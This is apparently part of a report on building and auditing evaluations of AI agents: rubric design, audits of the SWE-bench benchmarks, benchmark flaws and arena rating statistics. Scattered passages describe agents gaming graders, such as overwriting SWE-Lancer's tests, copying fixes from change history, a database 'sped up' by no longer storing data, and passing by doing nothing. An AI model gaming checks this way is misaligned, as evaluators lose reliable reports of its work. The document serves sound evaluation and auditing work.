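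| The spring briefing is unchanged | Yes | A program compares it with the original |
| The new table keeps the old layout | No | A colleague compares the two |
| A note gives the date of the release | No | A colleague looks under the table |
| The agent mentions that it set aside the provisional figures | No | A colleague reads its message |

Another of the twelve tasks reads: "Could you do me a page on this eviction report for the councillor? She'll read it on the train." The report found that evictions fell overall but rose among private tenants.

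| Requirement | Condition of passing? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The summary states that evictions fell overall | Yes | A colleague reads it |
| It states that they rose among private tenants | Yes | A colleague reads it |
| Every figure in it matches the report | Yes | A colleague looks up each one |
| The agent sent no email | Yes | Look in the test account's sent folder |
| The summary fits on one page | No | Open the file |
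| It mentions that the report covers only six cities | No | A colleague reads it |
| It explains "no-fault eviction" in plain words | No | A colleague reads it |

*DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents with rubrics, recommends that each item test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information a marker needs. "Covers the main findings" would break all three rules, so the office gives each finding its own line. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of models' command of Saudi dialect, adds that items should not overlap, so the third item in the rent rubric compares the text with the agent's own table. If it compared the text with the official release, the agent could fail two items for one wrong rent.

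Suites differ in how many items they use per task and whether they score them on a scale. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of banking, consulting and legal work, averages about four true-or-false items per task and includes only essentials. *LifeSearch* averages about twenty, each weighted and labeled as a must-have or not. *DuMateBench* (2026) scores each item from 0 to 4. A scale can capture differences in qualities like readability, but markers then have to agree on what separates a 2 from a 3. Yes-or-no items suit the office better because it has to accept or reject each draft.

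An item should be a condition of passing if the office would reject a draft in which only that item was wrong. The office would reject a draft with a wrong rent, because the error could end up in a council decision. A missing date, or a summary that runs two lines over the requested page, takes seconds to fix, so neither needs to be a condition. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test of agents on professional projects, gives its "fatal-gate" items no weight and checks them separately from the weighted score. Conditions can also control the order of marking. In *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for physics tasks, an answer file must be readable before its contents can earn credit.

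Making every requirement a condition for passing can give a misleading result. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits a group and name the files that support its choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 met all nine requirements, and 518 failed solely because they did not name the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The request did ask for the files, so the failures were real, but most of the failed attempts would have satisfied someone who only wanted to book dinner.

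### Why an average can mislead

An agent with a higher average rubric score can produce fewer acceptable drafts. For example, one agent might meet six of the seven items on every task but always fail a condition. It would average 86%, but the office couldn't use any of its drafts. Another agent might meet all seven items on eight tasks and only three items on the other four. It would average 81%, but two-thirds of its drafts would be acceptable, making it the better choice despite its lower average.

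The office also cannot work out one number from the other. If an agent meets each of four conditions in 90% of runs, it could meet all four in anywhere from 60% of runs, if the failures all fall in different runs, to 90%, if they fall in the same ones. If the failures are independent, the figure is about 66%.

Anthropic recommends partial credit because it considers a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund better than one that fails immediately. Koc and colleagues give no partial credit. Partial credit is useful to someone trying to improve an agent, but the office needs the share of acceptable work to make its decision. It can record both without extra work, and Steunebrink also argues that tests should produce diagnostic results as well as an average.

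Grading items about an agent's actions requires inspecting the environment. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared two automatic graders on items such as whether an agent had sent a message. The grader that could inspect the environment was wrong 13.6% of the time, versus 34.8% for the other. The office therefore checks the sent folder to confirm that the agent sent a message.

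Fixed benchmarks usually have graders that take more work to build, such as a program for each task. The extra work is worthwhile when hundreds of teams will use the grader, but it would take the office longer than marking 72 drafts by hand.

### A human comparison

The office already has its staff's finished work for all twelve tasks. Someone removes the names and mixes these documents with the agents' drafts, so the markers don't know which is which. If a staff member's briefing fails a condition, the office is probably asking more of the agents than of its staff.

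Comparing the agent with old work favors the human, though, because the original author may have asked questions and corrected mistakes after feedback. For four of the tasks, the office asks a colleague who did not do the original job to do it from the same files and instruction, without help. At 90 minutes each, this takes six hours. The office also times these jobs to check the 90 minutes that its decision rule assumes.

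Benchmark makers have to recruit people to establish a human baseline, and some go without one. *APEX-Agents* records experts' estimates of how long each task would take a professional. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on improving published scientific models, acknowledges that its main gap is the lack of a human baseline. When benchmark makers do pay for a proper human comparison, every later user benefits.

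### Checks before use

The office should try to break the suite before trusting any result. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write graders, uses four kinds of trial answer: a reference solution, valid variants of it, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. The office can make one of each for most of its tasks in an afternoon.

Each task should have a **reference solution** that passes its checks, such as a colleague's corrected briefing. Bercovich adds that the task's author should be able to show every step from the instruction to the answer. Otherwise the solution may depend on something only the author knows, and no agent could fairly be expected to reach it.

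The grader should also pass a **valid variant**, such as a briefing with a different file name or with the rents written as "£1,050" instead of "1050". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. One of several faults was a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the problems and used a less restrictive harness.

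**An ordinary error.** A table filled with the provisional rents should fail.

**An empty submission** should also fail, but an agent that does nothing still meets some of the requirements. In the summary task, it sends no email, and its blank document fits on one page and contains no wrong figures, so an average over the seven items would give it 43%. The conditions prevent it from passing because the two findings are missing.

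A colleague looks for a way to pass without doing the task, and finds that pasting the report's opening summary onto a page meets all four conditions. The office would not send that page to a councillor, so it adds a fifth condition, that the page must explain "no-fault eviction".

Shortcuts can be hard to foresee. The Hugging Face guide builds a test in which agents fit curves to the peaks in a graphene sample's light spectrum to estimate how many defects the sample has. According to PyTorchKR, a script that only read off the heights of the peaks produced the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The test now also checks the fitted values for each peak. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes a coding agent that made a database about six times faster by no longer storing the data.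 The test values followed a pattern, so the program could calculate each requested value instead. To find such shortcuts, Bercovich suggests telling an agent to cheat and then reading the trajectory to see what it tried.

The office then does a dry run of all twelve tasks with a third agent, so that it doesn't adjust the suite to suit one of the two candidates. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) recommends looking at the number of steps and tool calls before the score, since an agent that stopped after two steps may never have received its files. In the Hugging Face example, the trajectories showed that 11 of one model's 13 failures had no output file at all and only two had a bad fit, a difference that wasn't visible in the score. Bercovich is also suspicious when several agents give the same wrong answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends that benchmark makers replay a sample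 of tasks before release. Broken tasks caused 4.7% of the failures it reports.

Finally, two colleagues mark the twelve dry-run drafts separately and compare their answers item by item. For example, if they disagree about "keeps the old layout" because the agent added a column for the yearly change, they can reword the item as "has the same columns in the same order". Steunebrink also recommends a pilot with human judges.

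The office can revise the rubric on the third agent's drafts and then freeze it before the candidates' runs. Revision is useful because agents find valid approaches that the author never considered, which is why Bercovich describes grader design as a process of discovery. The freeze matters because markers tend to change their criteria as they mark. *DuMateBench* likewise fixes its rubrics before evaluating any output, to stop the criteria from adapting to one agent's work.

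### Having a model build the suite

Models can do some of this work, but their output needs checking. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to write evaluations for 20 agents. Without guidance, the assistants tended to produce more than twelve measures per agent and to emphasize measures such as response time over whether the agent had succeeded. Some planned a careful rubric and then wrote code that only counted keywords. The evaluations ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt in 17.5% of cases. Adding written procedures, templates and up-to-date software documentation raised this to 65%, so about a third still needed repairs.

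Some systems judge a new suite by whether it ranks models in the expected order. *Benchmark Factory* describes a 40-task suite that passed such a test within an hour, with newer Claude models scoring higher than older ones. *EvalBuilder* (2026) has an agent design a small, cheap suite that preserves the ranking from an expensive benchmark. Either method can expose a badly broken suite. For the office, however, an unexpected order might be the most valuable result, for example if the cheaper agent was better at rent tables. To avoid discarding such a result, *Benchmark Factory* removes tasks only for defects. When one model matched or beat a supposedly stronger one, *Benchmark Factory* changed the expected order and kept the tasks.

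Guides also differ on whether models should write the tasks. Bercovich objects to model-written instructions because they tend to be wordy and seem written to help the agent succeed. Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks using its coding agent. The office avoids the dispute because its instructions are old emails. It can still use a model to sort the 144 jobs into kinds, suggest rubric items and look for shortcuts. hamel.dev's *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* divides the work similarly, with ready-made instructions for a coding agent to select varied trajectories and build a page where people can annotate them.

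### Keeping the suite useful

Any change to a task, its files or its rubric can change the scores. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends versioning tasks, environments and graders together, and *HEPTABench* requires every comparison to state which rubric it used. When the office makes explaining "no-fault eviction" a condition, it starts version 2 and grades every draft in the comparison against that version.

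Benchmark makers often retire tasks that every agent can do, because those tasks no longer distinguish between agents. Anthropic moves them to a second suite, which it runs to check that the agent can still do them. The office, however, should retire a task only when that kind of job no longer comes up, because removing easy tasks lowers the score even when neither the agent nor the work has changed. For example, an agent that produces acceptable drafts on nine of the twelve tasks scores 75%. If the office retires five tasks that the agent always passes, the score drops to four out of seven, or 57%.

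After seeing an agent fail, staff will improve its standing instructions. If they use all twelve tasks to do this, the score may rise because the instructions now fit those tasks, with little benefit for new work. The office could guard against this by holding back four tasks for the final comparison, but four would give a very imprecise score. Since new requests arrive every week, it can instead draw a fresh set from the following month's log.

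A fixed benchmark has no such supply, so its makers often keep some tasks private. PyTorchKR reports that 60% of one widely used index of model ability relies on private tests or withheld answers. Secrecy reduces contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The Hugging Face guide proposes that people who keep their questions private should still publish the harness, the scoring method and the reasons behind the task design. The office could do the same, and add a sample task that uses invented files instead of its clients' documents.

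To let another team rerun the test, the office needs to save the following for every run:

- the exact instruction and a copy of the starting files
- the names, versions and settings of the model and harness
- the date, the time limit and the cost
- the trajectory and everything the agent produced
- each marker's answer to each item, with the rubric version
- whether the run counted, and if not, why

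It is easy to forget to record which runs were accepted and which were retries or technical failures. Koc and colleagues report 84,600 attempts, but their exported results don't include such a list. Their archived records reproduce the published pass rates for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and harness. Checking the other 15 would require the missing list.

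## Audits of fixed benchmarks

Several groups have checked fixed benchmarks task by task and found some errors that lower scores and others that raise them. The most detailed audits cover two collections of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

Both collections use past changes to real software projects. For each one, someone reported a problem or requested a feature, and a programmer wrote the change along with tests for it. The agent receives a description of the task and the code as it stood before the change. A program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen on the agent's finished work. Some check the requested change, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The agent has to pass all of them.

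### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this screening was not enough. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked any issue they raised.

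In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, the tests for a task on pylint, a tool for checking Python code, require a function called "get_annotation". The description doesn't mention that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work outside the description. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three problems, but the task description included only one. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

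Both faults lower scores. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faulty tests may explain much of this slow progress. However, the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not audit. OpenAI was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers, because it chose tasks that o3 had trouble with. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect code.

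OpenAI's second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would add about 6 percentage points to its score. The tests for one of these tasks, from the website framework Django, require a setting called "edit_only" that the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a Django version from around that time that had introduced the setting, and to hidden tests that would check the new behavior.

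OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and 15 turns to find out what the other model had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce a reference solution or exact details of a task. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a task's description and its fix when given only the task's identification number.

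These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores. The increase is probably largest on faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the arbitrary details that the tests require. OpenAI found some evidence of this.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

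An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways.

Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could read each project's files, run the tests and investigate why models had failed. This helped them separate instructions that an agent could clarify by reading nearby code from those that omitted something essential. Several agents examined each task independently, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

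Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged it from its description, tests and reference solution before consulting the automated analysis. If they disagreed or were unsure, the task was investigated further. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It sorts the defects into four kinds:

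- **Overly strict tests** require details that the description does not specify, so they reject working solutions.
- **Underspecified descriptions** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. They also cause correct work to fail.
- **Misleading descriptions** contradict the tests or point the agent toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.
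- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. This raises scores.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The 30% estimate may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them quicker to find fault. The two counts differ by 49 tasks, which suggests that reasonable reviewers can disagree about what makes a task broken.

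A smaller audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, avoided the filter by examining 100 randomly sampled tasks with the help of Claude. It was posted the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Many tasks had tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task, for example, is to let people register on a forum without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another, the original programmers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests require the same mistake, so an agent that correctly follows the instructions fails.

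Many of the broken tasks also seem too easy to pass, given the published scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them, because it could score at most 70% without passing any. It may have benefited from weak tests, memorized solutions or lucky guesses about missing requirements. These undeserved passes partly offset the correct solutions that other broken tasks reject, so the total score could be too high or too low.

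OpenAI attributes many of the defects to the source of the tasks. Programmers wrote the original descriptions for colleagues, often during long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one change. Reusing this material gives benchmark makers thousands of realistic problems with ready-made tests, but those tests were never meant to accept every valid solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models.

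### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also pass a task by finding the answer or changing the grader. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's change history. Such copying raises scores, especially for agents that look for answers.

Benchmark users can block some of these shortcuts. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group, which tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark of the same name without network access and deletes all change history after the date of the original problem report. These measures stop an agent from looking up the human solution during a run, but they cannot remove a solution the model learned in training.

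Zhu and colleagues developed a checklist for finding such problems before anyone relies on a score. It covers whether succeeding at a task requires the ability being tested, whether the grader passes only attempts that succeeded, and whether the benchmark's makers report known weaknesses and statistical uncertainty. The researchers drew the items from 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of errors and their own experience, then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks or environments, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

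The largest errors include these:

| Benchmark | What went wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On deliberately impossible requests, the grader passes an agent that does nothing | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
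| WebArena | The grader overlooks irrelevant text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show how much an agent could gain from a fault, which may be much more than ordinary agents gain. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent that does nothing outscores one built on GPT-4o, but a capable agent may also get credit on the impossible requests by correctly refusing them. The OSWorld and KernelBench figures are better evidence of errors in real results because they come from re-examining the work of actual agents.

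SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's contents and replace the files without knowing the password. It could therefore substitute a test that always passes and score 100%.

The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, an agent has to make the site's database pause. The original grader checked that the pause command appeared in the database log, but not that the database had run it, which overestimated performance by 32.5%. Another attack required the website to contact a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

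### How common the problems are

Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, so their results don't establish how common such faults are in general. Bean and colleagues reviewed a broader range, but they mostly examined how researchers design and justify benchmarks and did not test individual graders. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, of which 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

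One expert answered a standard set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into categories. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so percentages that depend on judgment are approximate.

About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and many of the benchmarks it includes test question answering rather than agents. It therefore shows weak practices in benchmark design but gives no error rate for agent tests.

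The review also suggests that researchers favor tasks that are easy to check. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching against a reference answer, and 40.7% used no other method. Only 1.8% relied entirely on human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Choosing only well-defined tasks, which are easy to check, can make agents look better at work in general than they are, even if the benchmark grades every attempt correctly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI tried models on its own work, the leading ones did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and worse on open-ended tasks that required judgment.

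Epoch AI began publishing its own benchmark reviews in October 2026 to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A review can label a benchmark "Verified" or "Flawed", or conclude that there is not enough information to decide. On October 23, Epoch AI announced that it had rated one benchmark Verified and three Flawed, and that it had too little information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are.

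Epoch AI has also found serious problems in one of its own benchmarks, FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that it keeps unpublished. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that a later AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A benchmark's owner can greatly underestimate its error rate, even when the owner specializes in evaluation and tries to be cautious.

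### Whether rankings survive the errors

A benchmark with many errors may still identify the better agent. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of failed attempts and wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of successful ones. An agent with a true success rate *p* will then have an expected score of

a(1 − p) + (1 − r)p = a + (1 − a − r)p

If *a* and *r* are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, a better agent still has a higher expected score. With *a* = 10% and *r* = 20%, for example, agents with true success rates of 60% and 70% would score 52% and 59%. Both scores are too low and the gap is smaller, but the order is correct.

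Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and accepts most criticisms of them. Yet benchmarks helped researchers find better methods for decades, and he attributes much of this success to stable rankings. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot from messy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

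Hardt's group has also studied labels from unreliable annotators. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says it is best for benchmarking to collect one label per item, even if some are wrong. With a limited budget, adding items helps more than rechecking the same ones, although it cannot correct a test that always rejects the same valid solution.

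Hardt qualifies the claim about stable rankings for today's language models. In the ImageNet era, models trained on the same data, but developers now train on different and often unknown data. A weaker model may score higher because it saw more material resembling the test. For example, suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks accept only the original solution, and the rest have perfect graders. One agent can solve 80% of the tasks but remembers no solutions, so it scores 56%. Another can solve only 70%, but it remembers the original solutions to a third of the faulty tasks, so it scores 59%. The formula no longer ensures the correct ranking because the grader's errors affect the two agents differently.

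Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. A company choosing between finished products usually cannot do this. Hardt also warns that the stability of rankings "does not extend to multi-task benchmarks in the LLM era". Designers of a benchmark that combines rankings from many tasks must decide how to weight them, and under some methods, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

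Evidence on whether benchmark defects change rankings is mixed. Zhu and colleagues report that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard incorrect, though a position counts as incorrect even if two neighboring entries should only swap places. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another coding benchmark, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on its index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The replacement also changed the tasks, so defects in SWE-Bench Pro may not explain the whole difference.

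*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the grader. It compares how models rank for safety under different benchmarks and scoring methods. Models at the top and bottom mostly kept their places, while some in the middle moved a long way, one of them ranging over nine positions. The study concerns harmful replies rather than agents' work, but if the same pattern holds for agents, a faulty benchmark may be good enough for a buyer to rule out a very weak agent but unreliable for choosing between two similar ones.

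### Errors in user-defined suites

Audits of fixed benchmarks do not show that user-defined suites have fewer errors. Critics could examine SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks and tests were public and unchanged, and many developers had a reason to check a score they all used. Having five engineers review each of 286 tasks takes at least 1,430 reviews, which is worth paying for when an industry relies on the result. Usually only the owner checks a private suite, and the FrontierMath case suggests that owners can miss many errors.

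Vague requests are a likely source of error. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* asserts that vague requests are more common in companies' own sets of programming tasks. Faros AI promotes its own grading method as the solution, so this is weak evidence of how common they are.

Private tasks and human graders help avoid some faults of public benchmarks, such as contamination and overly strict tests. But people can also pass faulty work, so suite owners should recheck some passes as well as failures. If they check only failures, as OpenAI mostly did with SWE-bench Verified, they will correct errors that lower an agent's score but miss those that raise it.

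## Platforms where users set the task and compare two agents

Public comparison platforms collect tasks from hundreds of people, whereas a private suite covers one owner's work. Each person judges two agents on their own task, and the platform combines the votes into one ranking. Because each agent attempts only a fraction of the tasks and faces different opponents, the platform must also put the results on a common scale.

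### Computer Agent Arena, from desktop to vote

A user of Computer Agent Arena types a request and compares recordings of two anonymous agents working on identical cloud desktops. Wang and colleagues prepared more than 600 starting states for these desktops from 89 popular websites, 472 of their subdomains, 12 applications and 97 files. They change the files' contents every month so that agents can't adapt to them. The user can keep the prepared desktop, upload a file, open particular web pages or copy in a software project.

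The platform picks two agents at random and runs them at the same time, so a website that changes during the day changes for both. At each step an agent receives a screenshot and replies with an action such as a click or some typing. It can also declare the task finished, give up, or ask the user a question. A run lasts at most 50 steps. Agents with official software, such as OpenAI's Operator, use that software, and the other general-purpose models use a standard harness that the researchers wrote.

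Besides voting, users mark each agent's work as correct, partially correct or wrong, and they can add labels for things like safety and efficiency. A comparison takes about 15 minutes and costs about $1.24, including 72 cents for the models and 50 cents for a paid judge.

Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes, 1,773 from public visitors and 1,645 from people they paid through Prolific, a recruitment service for research. They discarded invalid submissions and removed the weakest agents, which left 2,201 votes on 12 agents. They count 1,058 users, 821 of them paid. An appendix lists only 481 paid participants with 682 valid votes, possibly from an earlier stage of the project, so it is unclear how much of the ranking depends on paid users. Their share matters because people paid to think of a task may not choose one they would actually give an agent.

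The researchers also removed duplicate requests, small talk, and tasks unsuited to an agent that works through the screen, including those that needed an online account or a payment. There are good reasons not to give an experimental agent passwords or payment details, but this rule excludes much of what people do on a computer. Taken literally, it would exclude the platform's own example of posting a CV to Slack.

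### From votes to ratings

Computer Agent Arena ranks agents with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. The model gives each agent a positive number, its strength. If two agents have strengths a and b, the probability that the first wins is

a / (a + b)

An agent three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three votes out of four. Suppose A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C equally often. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these results, so the model predicts that A would beat C in nine votes out of ten, even if the two have never been compared.

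Real votes rarely fit this exactly, so a program finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. It adjusts them until each agent's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, counting a tie as half a win for each side. An agent that has never lost would get an infinite strength, so platforms usually add a small penalty on extreme values.

The rating model adjusts for the strength of the opponents each agent faced. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports votes on agents that analyze data. MiMo V2.5 Pro won 38.1% of its comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna won 38.9%, but MiMo has the slightly higher rating because its opponents were stronger on average.

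Platforms usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

rating = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(strength)

On this scale, a gap of 400 points is a tenfold difference in strength. Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings. On Computer Agent Arena, Claude Sonnet 4 is rated 1167 and Operator 1064. The gap of 103 points means that Claude Sonnet 4 is 10^(103/400) ≈ 1.81 times as strong, so its predicted chance of beating Operator is 1.81/2.81, or about 64%.

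This 64% includes half of the ties, which made up about a third of all votes. If these two agents tie at the same rate, Claude Sonnet 4 would win outright in about 48% of comparisons, tie in 33% and lose in 19%.

Kovuru and Jannu (2026), whose company runs a platform for comparing computer-use agents, describe in *CoArena* how to update agents' ratings after each vote, much as chess organizations update players' ratings after each game. The winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning), and the loser drops by the same amount if K is the same for both. With K = 12, Claude Sonnet 4 would gain about 4 points for beating Operator and lose about 8 for losing to it. Because these ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrive, Kovuru and Jannu show them only as a preview and publish ratings fitted to all the votes at once. Wang and colleagues also fit all the votes together.

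### How precise the ratings are

Kovuru and Jannu also calculate how many votes a rating needs. After n votes between two evenly matched agents, the standard error of the gap between their ratings is 2/√n on the natural logarithm scale. One unit on that scale is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A 95% interval therefore extends 1.96 × 174 × 2/√n ≈ 681/√n points either way, which is 68 points after 100 votes and 22 after 1,000. The interval is wider when the agents are unevenly matched. The same formula gives a rough margin for one agent's rating when its opponents' ratings are well established, though frequent ties make the true margin somewhat smaller.

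The table below shows the Computer Agent Arena leaderboard. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is useful as evidence about the method but of little use for judging what agents can do now.

| Agent | Rating | Votes | Runs marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
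| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 266 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 504 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 432 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

The votes clearly separate the top eight agents from the bottom four, but often can't separate agents with adjacent ranks. CoAct-1's rating, based on 110 votes, has a margin of error of about 65 points, so it could belong anywhere from third place to eighth. The margins for OpenCUA and GPT-5 are about as wide.

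First place is uncertain too. The top two agents' ratings are only 27 points apart, and given the vote counts, each interval should extend roughly 30 points either way. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' report that the two intervals do not overlap. Users also marked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs correct slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4's.

The researchers say they could reliably detect a 50-point difference, but they assume more than 200 votes for each pair of agents. Twelve agents make 66 pairs, so the 2,201 votes average about 33 per pair, although votes against shared opponents also provide some information. The researchers also altered some votes at random. Judging by the correlations they report, altering 10% of the votes reversed the order of about one pair of agents in 15, and altering 30% reversed about one in five.

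### What won votes

Correctness had the strongest link to winning. Agents whose runs users marked correct more often also won more votes. When users marked both agents correct, speed made no consistent difference, and the winners finished only about one step and two seconds sooner on average. However, the same person gave both the mark and the vote, so an agent that looked convincing could have gained on both.

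Recovering from errors also seems to have helped agents win votes. One user asked for a PDF to be encrypted with a password and then reopened to check that the encryption worked. UI-TARS-1.5 repeatedly typed the password into a box it had not activated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ticked the option that activated the box, saved the file, closed it and reopened it with the password, and won the vote. Across many runs, agents won less often when they repeated near-identical actions, and more often when their written reasoning included words such as "retry" and "mistake".

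An agent could win a comparison without finishing the task. Another user wanted every "challenges" in a document changed to "difficulties", with the changes in red. The user marked both agents partially correct but preferred one. After studying 100 cases, Wang and colleagues concluded that users give credit for understanding the request, making useful progress and trying to fix mistakes. A script that checks only the final document would give two such failures the same score unless it awarded partial credit.

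Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This makes sense for short requests that leave out a file name or a preference, but the questions may not be why those agents won. Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator were good at asking for missing details, but both were among the top four agents and may have won for other reasons. A better test would run the same agent on the same requests, with and without permission to ask.

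### Do the rankings reverse?

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe "striking ranking reversals relative to static benchmarks". Their main comparison is a table of only five agents, showing their final arena ratings beside their ranks on three fixed benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, test only web browsing.

| Agent | Arena rating | OSWorld rank | WebVoyager rank | Online-Mind2Web rank |
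|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
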